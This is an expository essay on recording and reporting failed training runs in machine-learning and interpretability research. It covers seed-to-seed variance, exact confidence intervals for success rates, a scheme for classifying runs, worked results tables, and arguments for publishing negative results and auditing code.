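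The agents with RelP and those without a tool differed more in which fields they mentioned in their rules than in these low accuracies. The researchers scored the fields using F1, which penalises both missing fields and wrong ones. For rules with four fields, the agents with RelP scored 56.7% and those without a tool scored 34.0%. RelP had helped them find the right fields, but a tree of this depth has 15 branching points, and ten examples are too few to determine the thresholds. Accuracy can therefore be near chance even when a tool provides useful information, if the task also requires something the tool doesn't provide.

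Zhong and colleagues prove that a tool's output can raise the accuracy of the best possible predictor by at most √(I/2), where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the output and the model's decision, given everything else the predictor has. If the output contains nothing new, I is zero and so is the gain. A real agent might also gain nothing from informative output because it misreads it, so a lack of gain does not show that the output is uninformative.

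To test this, they examined the tools' scores for individual fields directly. For RelP, whether a field was part of the rule accounted for 55.5% of the variance in the scores. For the logit lens, it accounted for only 2.3%, while the identity of the field, such as colour or brand, accounted for 46.8%. The logit lens mostly revealed which fields were present, which the agents could already see in the input. It therefore probably produced no gain more because its output contained little information about the rule than because the agents couldn't use that output.

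The same comparison is possible for probes. Mishra and colleagues asked each model directly whether a medical statement was correct and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as a score. On the two smaller models, the probe's AUROC was 0.05 and 0.04 higher than that of the direct question. On the two larger ones, the two methods differed by at most 0.01, although the probes scored far above 0.5. For those models, the probe's remaining advantage was that it made its prediction before the model generated an answer.

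## Recording and reporting failed runs

An accuracy of 0.53 is often an average over several runs, and very different sets of runs can have the same average. Suppose researchers train a small model 16 times on a balanced yes-or-no task, changing only the random seed. If 15 runs score 0.50 and one scores 1.00, the average is 8.5/16 = 0.53. Training usually failed, but one run produced a model that solves the task. The average is also 0.53 if all 16 runs score about 0.53, but then every model is only slightly better than guessing.

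Listing the 16 scores distinguishes the two cases, while a significance test on the average can mislead. In the first case, the standard deviation between runs is 0.125, so the average has a standard error of 0.125/√16 = 0.031 and lies one standard error above chance. A t-test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17, even though one run got every item right, which guessing would almost never achieve on a test of reasonable size. In the second case, if scores vary by about 0.016 from run to run, the average lies more than seven standard errors above chance.

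Reporting the standard deviation as well doesn't fully solve the problem. Eight runs at 0.41 and eight at 0.65 have nearly the same average and standard deviation as 15 runs at 0.50 and one at 1.00.

When runs fall into two groups like this, the success rate is more informative than the average. Here it is 1/16, or 6%. If we treat each run as one trial, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 0.2% to 30%. Small numbers of runs leave a lot of room:

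| Successful runs | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| 0 of 16 | 0% to 21% |
| 1 of 16 | 0.2% to 30% |
| 6 of 6 | 54% to 100% |

If the true success rate is 1/16, three runs will all fail 82% of the time, and it takes 47 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Comparing two training methods takes even more runs. Fisher's exact test can make this comparison by applying the hypergeometric distribution to runs instead of test items. With 16 runs of each method, five successes against one gives a one-sided p-value of 0.086, and six against one gives 0.04.

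### Variation between seeds, machines and models

Real runs can come close to this pattern. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several large models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times with different seeds and scored it on the same 1,000 items:

| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Replies without the requested answer line |
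|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The overall average is 73.8, which is not close to any of the three scores. The logic score is balanced accuracy over three classes, so its chance level is 33.3. Seed 43 scored barely above chance, while the other two seeds scored more than 20 points above it. Seed 43's low score may reflect a change in how the model answers more than a loss of ability. In one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's models, changing the seed lowered accuracy on "true" items from 84.7% to 17.3% but left accuracy on the other two classes unchanged. They interpret this as a shift in the model's default answer from "true" to "unknown".

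With 1,000 test items, the sampling error is about 3.4 points in either direction. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that training noise is roughly twice that, but this is a rough estimate from three runs. The standard deviation between seeds was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. They suspect an occasional failure that affects about one run in three, but the exact interval for one failure in three runs is 1% to 91%.

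Even so, the extra runs were enough to make them withdraw five recorded conclusions, all based on differences smaller than the 7.7 points between the best and worst seed. They calculate that confirming their largest difference, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per training method, and that confirming a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40. Other measurements hardly varied, so a run can fail by one measure and succeed by another. The reasoning was entirely in Greek under all three seeds, and its typical length stayed between 132 and 152 words.

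#### The same seed on another machine

Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same result. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways, extra computations that stay inactive on the benchmark's prompts, in four language models. They then tested whether various detectors could recognise interventions on the models' activations that had changed the answer through such a pathway.

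Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code on a different GPU. Several AUROCs changed by up to 0.21, and the number of interventions that had worked through a planted pathway also changed. They attribute this to differences in a matrix decomposition and in the optimisation. Different GPUs can add numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently, and an optimiser may amplify these differences.

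AUROC is also unstable when there are few positive cases. Liu and Chen required at least five. With five positives and many negatives, the AUROC of a detector that ranks cases at random has a standard error of about 0.13, so they report averages over many configurations.

The paper reports how many configurations had any success, as well as the average success rates. One method it tests, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a direction in activation space along which swapping values between two prompts should change the answer. The paper also tests a restricted version that has to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal. This version changed the answer in an average of 9.5% of examples in one set of experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, and 9.8% in another on Pythia-1.4B. On Qwen it succeeded in only 6 of the 24 configurations, averaging 38% in those six, while on Pythia it had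 some success in all 24.

#### Random controls

Controls vary between seeds too. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for small groups of attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, that a model needs for continuing a repeated pattern. To test a group, Xu disabled it and compared the result with disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The main results used one random choice per model. Xu then repeated one version of the control with eight more seeds:

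| Model | Accuracy with all heads | Original random choice | Average of eight more | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |

The original seed was representative for OLMo, but for Pythia it produced a higher accuracy than any of the other eight, and Xu could not find a consistent explanation. This is not a great coincidence, since one of the nine seeds had to score highest. The spread of the nine results, from below 1% to 36%, is a more serious problem.

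Xu recommends at least five seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough when the effect is small. This saves computing time, but researchers who repeat only surprising controls will miss unrepresentative ones that happen to look normal. A single Pythia control could easily have landed near the original accuracy of 4.05% without raising suspicion.

#### Success on one model

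A method may also work on the model its inventors chose but fail on others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three steering methods, which change a model's behaviour by altering its computations while it runs. One of them, DoLa, favours words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. The original DoLa study reported results only for first-generation Llama models.

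On TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs, Da Silva and colleagues found that DoLa raised accuracy for two of ten models, left it unchanged for five and lowered it for three. They had chosen the best settings for each model, which if anything favours the method. The changes ranged from −5 to +6 points and averaged −0.1. Readers would conclude that DoLa has no effect if they saw only the average, or that it works well if they saw only the first Llama model.

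The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the demonstrations in a few-shot prompt with a single set of numbers inserted into the model. A function vector, for example, combines the average activations of selected attention heads. Da Silva and colleagues tested up to 36 models from 14 families. Many did not improve with the steering methods, and some got worse.

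### Defining failure before the first run

A failed run is one that researchers carried out as designed but that missed a success criterion they had set beforehand. The criterion has to state what they will measure, when they will measure it, and the threshold for success.

Whether a run counts as failed can depend on when its accuracy is measured. In another experiment, Xu trained a transformer with 51 million parameters on children's stories, using six seeds. Some of the texts mentioned a secret code that the model later had to repeat. With one seed, accuracy was about 0.05 at step 400, 0.92 at step 1,000, 0.84 at step 4,000 and 0.995 at step 10,000. If the threshold is 0.9, this run fails at steps 400 and 4,000 but succeeds at steps 1,000 and 10,000, so anyone who chooses the step after seeing the results can report either outcome.

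Under another seed, accuracy was 0.526 at step 2,000. This was far above chance, since guessing among the 512 possible codes would be right about 0.2% of the time. On a yes-or-no test, the same accuracy would look like chance. The model learned the task under all six seeds, which is still compatible with a true success rate of only 54%.

Researchers can sort every run they start into one of five categories:

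- A crashed run stopped before its final evaluation for a reason unrelated to the experiment, such as a power cut.
- An invalid run finished but did not follow the plan, for example because it loaded the wrong labels.
- A run completed at chance followed the plan and scored within a band around the chance level.
- A partly successful run followed the plan and scored above the band but below the success criterion.
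- A successful run followed the plan and met the criterion.

The band should be wide enough that a guesser rarely scores outside it. With 1,000 balanced test items, a guesser scores outside 0.45 to 0.55 about once in 700 runs. A band from 0.469 to 0.531 would contain about 95% of guessers' scores, so at least one of 15 guessing runs would more likely than not fall outside it. "Completed at chance" describes only the score, and a model that scores inside the band may still have learned a little.

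Some crashes count as failed runs because the configuration under test caused them. For example, if the training error grows too large for the computer to represent, the program may stop with an error message. Leaving out such runs would make an unstable training method look more reliable than it is.

A run should be declared invalid only for reasons unrelated to its score. People look much harder for bugs after a score of 0.50 than after a score of 1.00, though a bug can cause either. In the Cameroonian sentence pairs, each item in one language variety has a counterpart in the other with the same meaning and label. Ebika deliberately included the counterparts of the test items in the training data, a leak that would have looked like a success if it had happened by accident. Accuracy rose from 40.1% to 63.7% in one direction of transfer and from 45.6% to 60.5% in the other. The training sets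 were also somewhat larger, which may account for part of the gain.

A workable procedure is as follows:

1. Before the first run, write down the number of runs, the success criterion, the chance band and the reasons for excluding a run. Set the number of training steps too.
2. Let the program create a log entry when a run starts. If it writes the entry only at the end, crashed runs leave no record.
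3. Record the seed, configuration, code version, data version, software and processor, and save the answer to every test item.
4. Apply the same validity checks to all runs, preferably before anyone has seen the scores.
5. Repeat crashed and invalid runs with the same seed, and keep the original entries.
6. Publish the number of runs in each category, the score of every completed run, and the reason for each exclusion.

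Exploratory runs also belong in the log, labeled as exploratory. If the researchers change the criterion after seeing scores from planned runs, those runs become exploratory, and the new criterion needs to be tested on new runs.

### A results table and a rewritten paragraph

Suppose the researchers with 16 seeds set a success threshold of 0.90 on 1,000 balanced test items after 10,000 steps. They started 19 runs in all. A suitable table would look like this:

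| Outcome | Runs | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 2 | none | Seeds 4 and 11: the server restarted. Repeated with the same seeds. |
| Invalid | 1 | 0.512 | Seed 7: loaded an outdated label file. Repeated with the same seed. |
| Completed at chance | 15 | 0.478, 0.483, 0.487, 0.490, 0.493, 0.496, 0.498, 0.500, 0.502, 0.504, 0.507, 0.510, 0.513, 0.517, 0.522 | Within the band from 0.45 to 0.55 |
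| Partly successful | 0 | none | Above 0.55 and below 0.90 |
| Successful | 1 | 1.000 | Seed 13 |

With the same data, a careless author might write:

> We trained the model with several random seeds, excluding a few runs with technical problems. It learned the task to some extent, with an average accuracy of 0.53, and our best model solved it perfectly.

Every number in this paragraph is correct, but a reader would probably imagine a group of mediocre models with one particularly good one among them. A better version is:

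> We planned 16 training runs that differed only in their random seed, and defined success beforehand as an accuracy of at least 0.90 on 1,000 balanced test items after 10,000 steps. One run succeeded, with an accuracy of 1.000 (success rate 1/16, exact 95% interval 0.2% to 30%). The other 15 scored between 0.478 and 0.522, where guessing averages 0.5. Three further runs produced no valid result, two because the server restarted and one because it loaded an outdated label file. We repeated all three with the same seeds. The appendix lists every run.

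The rewritten paragraph leaves out the average because no run scored near it. If all 16 runs had scored near 0.53, the average would have been the right summary, and the success rate would have been 0 out of 16.

Ebika's paper is a good published example of reporting by seed. In one check, the models saw only the first sentence of each pair, which should say little about the label. The chance level is 1/3, or 38 right answers out of 114:

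| Language variety | Right answers under the three seeds | One-sided p-values | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon Pidgin | 43, 44, 40 | 0.19, 0.14, 0.38 | 37.1% |
| Camfranglais | 42, 51, 38 | 0.24, 0.007, 0.54 | 38.3% |

The averages are nearly the same, but one Camfranglais run was well above chance and another was exactly at chance. If Ebika had used only the second seed, the first sentence would have appeared to predict the label. The table shows that this result depended on the seed.

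The paper also breaks down its 276 training runs by experiment. Ebika used five-fold cross-validation, so five runs make up one score out of 114. Two of the conditions used identical English translations, which gave identical results, and the total counts both. The table has no row for the earlier exploratory runs in which Ebika chose the learning rate and batch size, though the paper mentions them.

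### Conclusions from successful runs only

Researchers studying how a model does a task it has learned can analyse the successful runs alone, as long as they state the condition ("in the runs that learned the task, ...") and give the success rate beside it. For instance, looking for the heads that retrieve a secret code makes sense only in a model that can retrieve the code. If only one of 16 runs succeeds, the conclusion applies to a single trained model.

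The condition for selecting runs must also be separate from the result reported for them. If 16 models guess on 100 items, about three will score 0.55 or more. Reporting their average of 0.57 as the accuracy of "the runs that learned" would be circular, because they were selected for scoring high. The selected runs need to be tested again on new items, as does the best of several prompts.

Successful runs can solve the task in different ways. With one of Xu's six seeds, four heads in the first layer did most of the code retrieval, and disabling them at step 4,000 lowered accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15. With a second seed, Xu's method identified four heads in the last two layers. Disabling those same four heads in the first model had almost no effect. A researcher who had trained only the first model could have described its circuit correctly but wrongly concluded that this kind of model always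 solves the task that way.

An intervention can even succeed because of something the researchers didn't intend to study. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways and counted an intervention as successful if it changed the answer. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", more than 80% of the successes depended mainly on the planted pathway, for each type of pathway that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. Keeping only the successful interventions would not have revealed that dependence.

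Failed runs make a closer comparison with successful runs than networks with random weights do, because they have the same architecture, training data and training length as the successful ones. Suppose eight runs learn a task, eight don't, and a probe detects a certain feature in all eight successful models. If it also detects the feature in seven of the failed models, the difference has a p-value of 0.5, and the feature probably doesn't explain the success. If it detects the feature in only two of them, the p-value is 0.0035.

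A comparison of one successful run with 15 failed ones can't reach the usual 0.05 significance threshold. Even if only the successful model has the feature, the p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625. More failed runs would lower it, but more successful runs would lower it faster and would also show whether successful models share the feature.

A feature found in successful runs but not in failed ones may have made learning possible, or it may have appeared because the model learned the task. Copies of the models saved earlier in training can help show which came first.

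### Publishing failures

The same problem arises between research groups. Suppose a training method succeeds in one run out of 16, and five groups each try it three times. Each group has an 18% chance of at least one success, and there is a 62% chance that at least one group succeeds. If only groups with a success publish, readers will see a success rate of at least one in three. The combined record of all 15 runs would give an unbiased estimate.

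Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, that the field should publish more negative results. They define a negative result as a failure to reject the hypothesis that a method performs no better than existing ones. An experiment with too few runs to detect an improvement also meets this definition, so a negative result is much more informative with a confidence interval or a power calculation.

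Karl and colleagues mainly argue that researchers who can't read about failed ideas will waste effort trying them again, often using considerable computing power. They compare the field to a learning algorithm that never receives negative feedback. They also argue that rewarding improved scores discourages risky ideas and careful re-implementations of existing methods. The improvements may also be unreliable. Karl and colleagues cite an analysis of machine-learning competitions which found that several winners' reported gains were smaller than the noise in the evaluation.

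A group that already publishes its successful runs can add the failed ones in a table, using a log it should be keeping anyway. This takes less time than writing a full paper about every failed idea, and few people would read most of those papers. Extra training runs are expensive for large models, so nobody can demand 40 seeds of each. A single repetition may still be worthwhile, as it was for Kirouane and Petrocheilos. If even that is too expensive, the paper can state that the result comes from one run.

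A count of failed runs is informative whatever caused them, because calculating a success rate requires the total number of runs. A single failure is often uninformative, since a run can fail for many reasons, such as a poor learning rate or too little training. To learn more from failures, researchers need a positive control, a case in which the method ought to succeed.

Liu and Chen found that, in unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This could have meant that their measure didn't work, so they tested it on the models with planted pathways. It caught 80% to 94% of the cases in which the pathway had pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which each neuron had stayed within it. The negative result is therefore good evidence against reliance on pathways that push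 individual neurons out of range, but almost no evidence against reliance on pathways that keep each neuron within it.

The most serious objection to publishing failed runs is that a failure may only be a bug. Kirouane and Petrocheilos nearly published such a failure when fine-tuning appeared to have made one model's Greek less grammatical. The program that separated the model's answers from its reasoning had left a stray marker in front of correct answers, and the language model grading them marked them wrong because of it. After they fixed the program and regraded the answers, they found that fine-tuning had made the model's Greek more grammatical.

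Bugs affect positive results too. Da Silva and colleagues found that the original evaluation of DoLa had treated unnormalised scores as log-probabilities, which could favour or penalise longer answers. That evaluation reported that DoLa raised one TruthfulQA measure from 0.41 to 0.64 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. With the scores computed correctly, the measure rose to 0.52. Withholding failures because they might be bugs would therefore remove only the errors that make methods look worse. It is more sensible to test the code on a case with a known answer before claiming that a method fails, and to publish the individual outputs so that others can find any remaining errors.

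### Auditing interpretability research and its code

Many useful checks are too small to publish as a paper. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose an online platform where researchers could post replications, criticisms, partial results and negative results about published work, and revise them at any time. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs the same task. A third study later found that both were partly right, and that differences in method had prevented a direct comparison.

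Lan and colleagues want experienced researchers to turn the most useful checks on the platform into guidelines. Their first examples include testing a method on random models or scrambled labels, and evaluating it on random or complete sets of data while reporting the cases where it fails. They also propose tracing each claim to the experiments, assumptions and other claims it depends on. If an experiment turned out to be wrong, readers could see which conclusions to recheck.

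They acknowledge that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should rely on an audit system before it has been shown to work in practice. People also might not use the platform. Karl and colleagues note that an online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning has seen little activity in recent years. A platform may attract more activity because posting a comment takes less work than writing an article, but it would still depend largely on volunteers.

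Lan and colleagues also mention Second Look Research, which aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and safety studies in one place. Anyone who checks a study's code has to decide how closely the results should agree, and this depends on how much of the experiment they repeat:

| Check | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| Recalculate the scores from the saved answers | Exact, apart from rounding |
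| Run the saved model again on the same test items | Very close, if the model doesn't sample its answers at random |
| Train again with the same seed on another machine | Possibly no closer than with a new seed |
| Train again with new seeds | Within the spread between the original runs |

Ebika reports that repeating the analyses from the saved files gave identical results. Ebika had not tested whether another GPU would produce identical transcripts in the study's separate speech-recognition experiment. An auditor who repeated Liu and Chen's GPT-2 experiment on a different GPU and got an AUROC 0.2 lower would not necessarily have found a mistake. But if an AUROC recalculated from saved outputs differed by 0.2, the code or the reported number would almost certainly be wrong.
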